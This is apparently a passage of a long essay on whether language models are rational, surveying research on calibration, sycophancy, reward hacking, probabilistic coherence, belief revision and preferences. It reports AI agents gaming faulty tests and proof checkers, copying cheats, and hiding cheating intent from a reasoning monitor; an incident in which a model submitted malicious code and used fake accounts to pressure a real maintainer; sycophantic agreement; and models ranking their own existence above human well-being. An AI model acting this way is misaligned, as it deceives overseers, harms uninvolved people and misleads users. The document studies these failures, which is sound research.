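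Users hardly ever state a penalty, as Kalai and colleagues concede, and this weakens the proposal. A model that handles stated penalties perfectly would still have to work out how much a wrong answer would matter to someone who just asks a question. OpenAI's guidance to its models ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking rules out the birthday guess, which was almost certain to be wrong, but it doesn't settle whether a model should answer when it is 60% confident.

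### Uncertain inside, confident outside

A pupil who guesses in an exam may know exactly how unsure she is. The same may be true of a model, depending on whether post-training preserves its uncertainty.

The best-known evidence that post-training damages calibration is a comparison OpenAI published in 2023. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained version of GPT-4 gave the answer options probabilities that closely matched how often they were right. After reinforcement learning, its probabilities matched less closely.

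If training rewards only right answers, we should expect a model's output probabilities to stop matching the evidence. Suppose a question has four options, and the evidence makes B 40% likely to be correct and each of the others 20% likely. A model trained to predict should give B a probability of 40%. If it then picks an option at random according to those probabilities, it will be right 0.4² + 3 × 0.2² = 28% of the time. A model that always picks B will be right 40% of the time, so the reward pushes the probability of B towards 100%, although the evidence for B is no stronger than before. The output probabilities then describe what the model will do rather than how likely B is to be correct.

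So a loss of calibration in these probabilities doesn't show that the model has lost track of its uncertainty, and there is some evidence that it hasn't. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activity helped to predict whether its answer was accurate. The check that compares two answers also works on models after post-training, which it couldn't do if they were as consistent when wrong as when right. In the birthday example, the model's uncertainty becomes visible only when its three different dates are compared.

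If a model represents its own uncertainty but guesses anyway, the fault is in how it uses that uncertainty, and a different reward should help. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which models were rewarded during training for answering "I don't know" to mathematics problems. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

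Models differ greatly in how readily they guess. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on classifying 200 invented microbe species. The prompt allowed "NA" for unknown species. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano classified only 0.5% of them, while a small Llama model classified 92%. Every model got the same names and instruction, so the difference must come from the models, and presumably from how their developers trained them.

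The reward can therefore explain why a model guesses, but it doesn't justify a guess that the instructions ruled out, as they did in the birthday example.

### When is agreeing with the user a mistake?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users more than it should. The reward is a likely cause here too. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) cites research showing that human raters, and the models trained on their ratings, give higher scores to responses that affirm the user.

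A model that changes its mind when a user disagrees may be responding to evidence rather than flattering the user. Suppose a model is 90% confident in an answer and the user objects. If users are twice as likely to object when the model is wrong as when it is right, then by Bayes' theorem the objection reduces the odds in the answer's favour from 9:1 to 9:2. The model's confidence should fall to about 82%, but it should keep its answer. It should switch only if users are more than nine times as likely to object when it is wrong as when it is right.

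Measuring sycophancy therefore requires separating it from reasonable updating. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for probabilities in three versions of each question. For example, a model might have to predict how a negotiation would end, given part of the conversation and new evidence. In the first version nobody expressed an opinion, in the second a named third party predicted an outcome, and in the third the user made that prediction. The difference between the model's answers to the second and third versions measures how much extra weight the model gives to an opinion because it is the user's.

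When asked directly for a probability, all six models in the main comparison moved further towards the user's opinion than towards the third party's. The effect was equivalent to moving from 50% to 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 50% to 76% for the smallest Llama model.

Atwell and colleagues also tested whether the models were coherent. They asked each one how likely the outcome was before the evidence, and how likely the evidence was if the outcome did or didn't happen. From these estimates, Bayes' theorem gives the probability the model should reach after seeing the evidence. The models' answers typically differed from this by about 30 percentage points, whether or not the user had expressed an opinion. Agreeing with the user usually increased the error when a model had already moved too far towards the outcome, and usually reduced it, by accident, when the model hadn't moved far enough.

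This second test is slightly too strict because it calculates the correct probability from the evidence alone. Any weight a model gives to the user's opinion therefore counts as an error, unless it happens to cancel another error. But a user who has taken part in many negotiations may have relevant information that the model lacks. The comparison with a third party is fairer, though it assumes the user is no better informed than a stranger.

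### Does the belief move, or only the answer?

A model that agrees with a user just to please them, without changing its view, may still have rational beliefs. If the user's claim changes what it believes, it is being too credulous.

Shapira and colleagues looked for this difference in two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and two of Anthropic's, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. They took multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly and added the user's claim that a particular wrong option was right. They told the model either that the user would see its reply or that only an independent grader would. In both conditions, they made clear that the score depended only on factual correctness. The false claim shifted the models' answers by about as much in both conditions, whereas a flatterer should agree less when the user won't see the reply.

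So the models probably weren't agreeing as a calculated way to please the reader, but they might have been agreeing out of habit. If training often rewarded agreement, a model could have learned to agree without checking who would see the answer, just as the CoinRun agent ran right without checking where the coin was. Shapira and colleagues accept that they can't directly establish what a model thinks beyond what it writes.

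They have further evidence that the models treat the user's claim as information. The same false claim also swayed the models when it came from somebody else, and more so when the source seemed more reliable. When the user and a trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's. However, an unsupported claim from the user persuaded the models more often than the same claim from a neutral third party.

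On this view, sycophancy is a useful ability that goes too far, and reducing it can weaken that ability. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. For half of the questions in this test, the model's original answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. A model can score well on a test of sycophancy by being stubborn, which is also a failure to respond to evidence.

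Sycophancy and responsiveness to reliable corrections seem to depend on some of the same weights. When the researchers removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Atwell and colleagues' results point to a related difficulty. They trained the smallest Llama model to give more Bayesian answers, which cut the user's extra influence by about 90%. But a third party's opinion, which had barely affected the model before, now influenced it considerably.

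Rewards for agreement may well have taught models to give too much weight to what users say. But in the experiment with the private grader, models got no credit for agreeing, so a model that gave up a correct answer because of an unsupported claim did badly by the only standard in its instructions.

### Cheating on the test

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Programming offers many opportunities for this because developers often reward models for code that passes automatic tests. A model can write code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer, or it can change the test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a review of such cases, reports that models that learn to cheat on some tasks may also cheat on unrelated ones.

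In *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, Constantin (2026) describes a large case of cheating that came to light in September 2026. Google DeepMind set 100 agents to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. All ran on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had instructions not to cheat. They had honestly solved 37 of the problems when one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. Successful submissions went into a shared library, where other agents could study them, and within 27 minutes no problems were left. 14% of the agents cheated, while about a quarter began auditing the others' work, refusing to take part or filing complaints.

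In this case, the agents' instructions made clear that the developers would object to cheating. The agents who complained were also copies of the same model as those who cheated, which suggests that the model could recognise the trick as cheating. But this doesn't prove that each cheating agent had the rule in mind when it broke it.

Vaid's review also describes an experiment in which a second system read a model's reasoning and lowered the model's reward when it detected signs of cheating. Under strong optimisation, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about its intention to do so. Training could have produced this result just by making the incriminating sentences less probable, so the result does not show that the model knew it was doing wrong and hid it. Either way, the reward was flawed because it favoured reasoning that looked honest, whether or not the work was honest.

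### How cheating spreads

Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to find out whether they learn to cheat from one another. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade code designed to get past the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the problem.

Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team's instructions, only 4 of 68 did.

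Examples had an even stronger effect. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the team's shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

These agents had some reason to cheat. If your employer has a rule against a shortcut, but you see a colleague take it and the employer accept the result, you have some evidence that the rule no longer applies. Agents often gave this reason for copying. They also cheated less when the evidence was weaker. In one experiment, telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

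But 68% is still a lot, and a mistaken belief about permission can't easily explain it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 cheated too, although the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected. They had an explicit rule against cheating and good evidence that it wouldn't be accepted. Vaid suggests that agents also copy a cheat because it shows them a method that works when every honest solution has failed the test. That would help explain the copying, but it isn't a good reason to cheat if the aim is to have the work accepted or to follow the instructions.

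The effect of seeing an accepted cheat partly carried over to a second problem, where the record was empty. Within the same conversation, the cheating rate on the second problem was 70% among agents that had seen one, compared with 32% among those whose first record had been empty. The rate fell from 70% to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Most of the influence therefore came from what was in the conversation, and the models' parameters did not change.

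Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' work. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and marked nobody's work as accepted. Over the next few rounds, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, though, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so exposure doesn't always have a lasting effect.

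Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may reflect differences in training, but it doesn't show that one company's models are always more honest. Vaid notes that in another group's experiments, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The faulty test explains why honest code failed, and past rewards for passing tests may explain why so many agents tried to get round it. Yet many could follow the rule when reminded of it. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. When an honest teammate posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 12 cheated, and after a second warning only 2 did. The message told them little that they couldn't have worked out, since the rule was already in their instructions. An agent that complies after a reminder can respond to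 the reason against cheating, so if it ignores that reason without a reminder, the agent is at fault as well as the test.

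## Do language models have coherent probabilities and preferences?

A model's stated probabilities and preferences can change with the wording of a question or an unrelated remark next to it. If its answers conflict, it is hard to say what the model's view is, or whether it has one. Behaviour can change just as easily. Many of the agents that cheated on faulty tests stopped when a teammate repeated a rule they had already read.

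### Betting against a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain. If she treats these numbers as fair prices, she will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. She spends £1.10 and gets back £1. A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is called a Dutch book.

In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that someone can make a Dutch book against a forecaster if and only if her probabilities are incoherent. For a finite collection of events, her probabilities are coherent if some probability distribution over the possible outcomes yields all of them. If such a distribution exists, every bet at her prices has an average payoff of zero under it, and so does every combination of bets. A combination that averages zero can't make a profit in every outcome. It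 is harder to prove the converse, that some combination of bets makes a profit in every outcome when no such distribution exists.

The theorem doesn't imply that an incoherent forecaster will lose money, since she can refuse to bet. Like a money pump, the sure loss exposes a conflict that exists whether or not anyone exploits it.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn the theorem into a measure of how incoherent a model is. They treat its probabilities as prices and calculate the largest profit a trader could guarantee for each unit staked:

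maximum over stakes b of [minimum over outcomes of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢ − pᵢ)], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and Mᵢ is 1 if the event happens in a given outcome and 0 if it doesn't. The trader's stake on the event is bᵢ, which is negative if she bets against it.

In one particularly incoherent set of answers, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's next daily return, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns, would be between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would be between −1 and 1. The first two ranges don't overlap and together make up the third, so the first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833.

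A trader can buy a third of a unit of each of the first two bets for 0.2611 in total and sell a third of a unit of the last for 0.2722. If the return is between −1 and 1, one of the bets she bought pays her a third, which is what she owes on the bet she sold. If it is outside that range, no bet pays anything. Either way she keeps about 0.011.

This profit also measures how far the model's probabilities are from coherent. Raising the first two by 0.011 and lowering the last by the same amount would make them coherent, and no smaller changes would.

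### A hundredfold difference between models

Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers from 15 models about 100 stock-days, each a single stock on one date between August and December 2025. Each prompt gave the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which gave 14 events to ask about, and asked each question in a separate conversation, as if it came from a different user.

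The average guaranteed profit was about 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and about 0.2 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005. Making Mistral's answers coherent would typically require changing at least one of the 14 probabilities by about 20 percentage points.

Accuracy varied much less, with average Brier scores (lower is better) ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. The range may be narrow partly because next-day returns are so hard to predict that even a very good forecaster would not do much better than a mediocre one. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

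Newer models were not always more coherent. GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, had the lowest score of the 15 models, making it more coherent than much more capable models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B to test what makes incoherence worse. They added a short note from the user to the prompt, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a remark that her phone battery was at 70%. Most notes made the answers significantly less coherent, some by a factor of about ten. The notes that reduced coherence most were an expression of optimism and a remark that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

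The last of these could make the model's probabilities incoherent. Suppose the model would otherwise give an event 30% and its opposite 70%. If the note moves every answer halfway towards 70%, the model will answer 50% and 70%, which add up to 120%. Even if the user's gut feeling were evidence, it couldn't be evidence for both an event and its opposite.

Adding a relevant news headline about the company also made the answers much less coherent, as did instructions on how to make a forecast. But when the model had to give all 14 probabilities in one answer, the incoherence almost disappeared.

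### Why a coherent forecaster can be wrong

Even a very foolish forecast can be coherent. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Nobody can make a Dutch book against him, because his probabilities are all 0 or 1 and are consistent with each other.

Conversely, a slightly incoherent forecaster can be very useful. Suppose it rains on 80% of days like tomorrow. Ann gives rain 5% and no rain 95%, while Ben gives them 80% and 21%. Only Ben is open to a Dutch book, but his forecast is more useful to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. By Joyce's theorem, some coherent pair of probabilities would be more accurate than Ben's whether or not it rains, but the improvement would be tiny compared with the difference in accuracy between his forecast and Ann's.

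Training for coherence alone can go wrong. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), small language models trained to resist Dutch books became far more coherent about claims and their negations, but in half of the runs their answers became uninformative. Adding a penalty for poor calibration fixed this in the smaller models. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, became almost perfectly coherent but was also almost completely certain of its answers to most questions.

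### When perfect prediction is incoherent

Dragonevskiy also proves that a model can be incoherent because it has learned its training text perfectly. Suppose half of the text on some subject comes from an author who asserts a claim, and half from an author who denies it. The first author writes formally 80% of the time, and the second 20%. A formal passage is then 80% likely to be by the author who asserts the claim, and a casual one 20% likely.

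A perfect predictor will therefore give the claim 80% after a formal question and 20% after a casual one. A trader who buys a £1 bet on the claim from the model for 20p after a casual question, then sells it back for 80p after a formal one, makes 60p whether the claim is true or false. More data or a larger network won't remove this inconsistency, because the model already predicts the text as well as possible. Pretraining never compares the model's answers to the same question asked in two styles.

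The model has arguably made no mistake, since style is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy agrees, and describes the problem as a mismatch between what training rewards and what users need. The two numbers conflict only if we treat them as probabilities that the claim is true. Users will read them that way, and a user's choice to write casually is not evidence about whether the claim is true.

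### Changing one's mind

A forecaster's probabilities can be coherent at every moment even if she updates them badly on new evidence. The models that Atwell and colleagues tested, for example, were far from following Bayes' theorem. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* gives some evidence that scale helps. Among models from five families with no training beyond pretraining, it found that larger and more capable ones followed the theorem more closely.

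Reasoning seems to help more. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented classes of protein and gave models the exact probability of each experimental result for each class. After each experiment, the model stated the probability that the protein belonged to each of eight classes. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the right class was at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian's. With reasoning, the newer models came very close to the correct probabilities, and one matched the ideal Bayesian throughout.

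The researchers then made the calculation too complicated to do with a formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the method needed but had no way to run one, so it reported invented results. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a suitable simulation and did almost as well as the ideal Bayesian.

These tasks mostly measure whether a model can calculate when given all the numbers. A game of twenty questions about animals came closer to testing the models' own judgement. The researchers asked the models how likely each answer would be for each animal, combined those estimates using Bayes' theorem, and compared the result with the probabilities the models gave after seeing all the answers. Reasoning improved the match for all three models that could use it, and the best model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

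### Expecting to change one's mind

Another test is whether today's credence equals the average of the credences you might have later, weighted by how likely you think each one is. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. If you expect to become more confident of something tomorrow, you should be more confident now. This test doesn't require estimating how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis.

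Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 30% chance that a patient has a disease. She is about to do a test that she thinks has a 40% chance of being positive. A positive result would raise her credence to 60%, and a negative one would lower it to 10%. Her expected future credence is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3, which equals her current credence, so her credences have the martingale property.

If a negative result would lower her credence only to 20%, her expected future credence is 36%, and a trader can make a Dutch book against her over time. Before the test, he buys a £1 bet on the disease from her for 30p. He also sells her a bet that pays 40p if the result is positive, and charges 16p, which is a fair price at her odds. After the test, he sells the first bet back to her at her new price, 60p or 20p.

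| Test result | Trader's gain on the disease bet | Trader's gain on the test bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 30p | −24p | 6p |
| Negative | −10p | 16p | 6p |

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) works out the largest share of someone's starting wealth that a trader can be sure of taking in this way. That share is D/(1 + D), where D is the gap between current and expected future probabilities. For the doctor, it is 0.06/1.06, or about 5.7%. In the paper's experiments on choosing which data to collect, incoherence often changed a model's choices, but how much harm this did depended mainly on the model's accuracy. The paper treats incoherence as a sign of a possible problem rather than proof of one.

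Some research has found that language models learning from examples in a prompt lack the martingale property, which means that probabilities shouldn't drift predictably without new information. *From Drift to Coherence* tested for the same fault in ordinary multiple-choice questions by having a model answer one question many times in a row. The model's own answers give it no new information about the question, so its probabilities shouldn't drift. They drifted at first but settled after enough repetitions. Extra training reduced the early drift without making the answers less accurate.

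### Giving up old beliefs

People often revise their beliefs without thinking about probabilities. The best-known theory of this is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) explains, the theory represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows from them. To revise the set, the person first removes whatever conflicts with the new information and then adds that information.

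*AGM-Bench* tested seven models on six of the theory's rules, using 2,400 invented scenarios. To see what the rules require, suppose you believe that a museum is open today and that its café sells soup, and then learn that the museum is closed.

- **Success:** you now believe that it is closed.
- **Consistency:** your new beliefs don't contradict one another, so you can't also believe that it is open.
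- **Inclusion:** you adopt only the new belief and what follows from it together with your old ones. You don't conclude that the museum has closed for good.
- **Preservation:** you keep beliefs that the news doesn't affect, such as the one about soup.
- **Vacuity:** if the news had conflicted with nothing you believed, you would simply have added it.
- **Extensionality:** it makes no difference whether the notice reads "closed" or "not open".

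The models nearly always accepted the new information and avoided contradictions, but they systematically broke the rules of inclusion and preservation. When they had to revise their beliefs several times, they often kept withdrawn information and dropped beliefs they had no reason to doubt. Two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better than ordinary chat models on a single revision, but their performance declined faster over a series of revisions.

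Camargo (2026) points out in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* that AGM describes how to revise beliefs rationally, so real cases that break its rules are irrational and don't refute it. But the success rule, which requires accepting new information, is hard to defend this way. A model that always believed the latest thing it read would satisfy the rule, and it would also give up a correct answer whenever a user objected. The rule makes sense only once someone has decided that the new information should be believed.

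The theory also covers contraction, which *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) describes as removing a belief without asserting its opposite. If the only person who told you the museum was open admits she was guessing, you should stop believing it is open, but you shouldn't conclude that it is closed.

These studies suggest that reasoning helps most when a model is given the whole problem at once and can calculate the answer. It is less clear whether reasoning helps a model keep track of what it should still believe after a series of changes, and the evidence on that comes from old models.

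### Do models have consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The model had to answer "A" or "B".

A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the researchers gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

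P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average utility is 0.8 higher than y's and the variances add up to 0.64, the fraction is 1 and the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If these utilities predict the model's choices well, its preferences are close to a single ranking.

Larger models fitted this description better. The researchers also picked sets of three outcomes and checked for circular preferences, like those of the academic with three contracts. A model that chose by tossing a coin would have circular preferences in a quarter of cases, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1%. Some of the rankings were alarming, such as those in which models valued their own existence more than human well-being.

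This is good evidence that models' stated preferences are not random, but weaker evidence that they are complete. The researchers took larger models' greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness. However, the question allowed only "A" or "B", so a model with a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, could not express it.

The method also hides the effect of order. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always chose "A" would appear indifferent. Combining the answers is reasonable for finding a ranking beneath the noise. But a model making a real decision sees the options in one order, and if order affects its choice, it may choose something it ranks lower on average.

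A model's answers can also depend on how a question is asked. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of what a user wanted and asked about flights, flats and hotels. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $400 for one flight and $300 for another, and the tickets cost $250 and $200. The first flight is worth $150 more to her than it costs and the second $100 more, so the second would have to be $50 cheaper for her to be indifferent between them. If the model answers $20 when asked for this discount directly, no single set of values fits all its answers.

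Ford and colleagues found large and persistent inconsistencies of this kind. These results don't contradict *Utility Engineering*, since a model can rank outcomes consistently but still be inconsistent about how much better one is than another. The models were also estimating somebody else's preferences, so their answers may not reveal much about their own.

### Preferences that change nothing

A consistent ranking might have no effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the *Utility Engineering* procedure with seven models and again found consistent preferences. The utilities they calculated predicted 94% of choices they hadn't used in the calculation.

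They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. They promised in the prompt that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other models then judged pairs of pieces without knowing which promise had accompanied each one.

Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since telling them how important it was to do well produced work that won 77% of the time. When the sponsor would pay for something harmful, the work got worse.

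Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices don't show that a model's preferences motivate it. A defender of the preferences could reply that a conscientious translator does equally good work whether or not she likes the client. But her ranking of clients would then be a poor guide to how she will work, and the same is true of a model's preferences.

### Acting against one's own judgement

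Recent research has found something similar to akrasia in language models. Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgement, as when a smoker who wants to live to ninety lights another cigarette.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project. The model also created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, a real person, into accepting the code. The attack did no harm.

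In the full technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. They started from the model's summary of its work just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the maintainer.

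With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test. Even with all 16, it attacked every time it continued the task. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 attempts. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have held back partly because it more often suspected that its behaviour was being tested.

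Strictly speaking, akrasia requires an agent to hold the better judgement while acting against it. Here the models gave that judgement when the researchers asked for it, in a separate continuation from the same summary. The models often attacked without explicitly reasoning about harm, which they did in 11% to 57% of attacks, depending on the model. Many of the attacks look more like thoughtlessness than weakness of will.

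When Mythos 5 did consider the maintainer, it often concluded that he was simulated. One of its reasons was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers found 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, all for the conclusion that he was not. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model, including less capable ones from the same company.

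Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete the task. They suspect that training in good behaviour carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they had no access to the training and regard their evidence as indirect. If they are right, the main fault was epistemic, because the model reached a convenient conclusion that its evidence didn't support and then acted on it.

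The opposite approach is to infer what a model could believe from its actions. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* sets out conditions under which no rational agent could hold a model's stated probabilities and act as the model does, and applies them to medical diagnosis. For example, a model isn't acting rationally on the risks it stated if it recommends treatment for a patient whose risk it puts at 20% but not for an otherwise identical patient whose risk it puts at 40%.

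### One believer, many or none?

Most of these conflicts are between answers in separate conversations. As with the three birthdays, they show incoherent beliefs only if the model as a whole is a single believer.

There is good evidence for treating conversations separately. Filbry and colleagues asked three models about future events, either in separate conversations or in a single one. They tested three rules: two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability, probabilities should add up to one, and a broader event should get at least as much probability as a narrower one. In separate conversations, the answers allowed a Dutch book more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for a Gemma model.

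Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules of probability, but that their answers don't come from a lasting view common to them. It is also possible that a model which can see its earlier answer of 30% just subtracts it from 100%, which doesn't require a settled opinion.

But conversations with the same model are much more alike than different people are. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B the same question five times in separate conversations, 95% of the answers were identical every time. Its small incoherence therefore came from stable tendencies that conflicted, rather than from fresh guesses that happened to differ. If a woman forgot every question as soon as she had answered it, but always gave rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance, we would say that her views about the weather were incoherent, even though she never had both in mind at once.

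Different evidence cannot explain the conflict either, because each of these conversations contained the same 60 returns. Only the question changed, and being asked whether a stock will rise is not evidence that it will or won't.

On Dennett's view, which ties belief to prediction, the answer may be a matter of degree. GPT-OSS-120B's answers were close enough to coherent that we can predict them well by treating the model as one forecaster who makes small mistakes. For Mistral Small 3.2, any single set of probabilities would miss at least one of its answers by about 20 percentage points, so there is little reason to think that the model as a whole has such a set.

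The incoherence can matter even if there is no single believer. Suppose a bank's London office sells a bond for £98 while its Tokyo office buys the same bond for £100. Neither trader need be irrational, but the bank is losing money and ought to fix this. A company that uses one model to answer thousands of customers is in a similar position. We can call its system irrational in the deflationary sense without deciding who believes what.

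Counting each conversation as a separate believer also changes the verdict on Mythos 5. On that view, one believer condemned the attack and another carried it out, so neither acted against its own judgement and there was no akrasia. But the attacker had the same information about the maintainer as the believer that condemned the attack, and either ignored it or explained it away.

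## Can a model fall short of the objective it was trained on?

In many of the examples so far, the model guessed, flattered or repeated a myth because that kind of answer scored well in training. But a model can also do badly on the objective it was trained on. If training rewarded right answers and the model still gets a sum wrong, the reward doesn't explain the mistake, and it isn't obvious whether the mistake is irrational.

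### Why models miss the optimum

A trained model almost never has the best possible parameters for its objective. One reason is that training uses only a sample of the text or tasks that the developers care about. Suppose a model learns to predict a fair coin from ten tosses, seven of them heads. Its average loss on those ten is lowest, at 0.61, if it gives heads a probability of 70%. But its average loss on new tosses will then be 0.78, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives heads 50%, because it has fitted the chance excess of heads in its sample.

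A network can also fall well short of the best score because its capacity is limited, as with GPT-4 on the rarer ciphers, or because training searches in small steps.

Recent figures suggest that models have fallen well short of their pretraining objective. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. The test text stayed the same, so the earlier models must have been well short of the best attainable score, though the figures don't show whether they lacked data, capacity or a better search. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that Anthropic's loss has been falling too,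 and points out that this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Pretraining loss therefore can't show how close a model is to the best score on its later rewards.

Even a model with excellent parameters will make mistakes if it picks each token at random according to its probabilities. These mistakes add up on long tasks. An agent that takes the right step 99% of the time, and can't undo a wrong one, will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents operate business software, found that the same model often got very different scores on the same task because small early differences between runs grew.

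Finally, the model may meet conditions unlike those of its training, as the CoinRun agent did when researchers moved the coin.

### Measuring the shortfall

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, treat this shortfall as a measure of irrationality. They start from the value of an action, which is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and then does as well as possible. The rational value loss of taking action a in situation s is

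Q*(s, a°) − Q*(s, a),

where Q* is the value of an action and a° is the best action available.

One of the games they used is Cliff Walking, in which an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. In the standard version, the agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall. The shortest route runs along the edge and takes 13 steps, while a route one square further back takes 15. An agent that takes the longer route makes one wasteful move, the extra step away from the edge, which has a loss of 2. Every other move is the best one from where the agent stands.

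Adding up the average losses over a whole task gives what Qian and colleagues call the rational value risk. They define it once for deployment and once for training, and call the difference between the two the rational risk gap. It has two sources:

- **The extrinsic gap** comes from a changed environment. Its upper limit depends on how much the starting positions and the effects of actions differ between training and deployment. The part due to the effects of actions grows with the square of the number of steps.
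- **The intrinsic gap** comes from how well the agent's learning generalises. Its upper limit falls as the agent trains for more episodes. It rises with the flexibility of the functions the agent could have learned, which the paper measures by how well they could fit random noise. Part of this limit remains however long training lasts.

To test the theory, the researchers trained agents on Cliff Walking and on a game about driving a taxi. The game sometimes replaced the agent's move with a random one during training, but never in deployment. The gap widened as random moves became more frequent in training. Varying the environment during training narrowed the gap, as did L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that discourages complicated solutions. At the best strength, this penalty cut the gap from 35.3 to 15.1 in the taxi game and from 206.7 to 150.1 in Cliff Walking.

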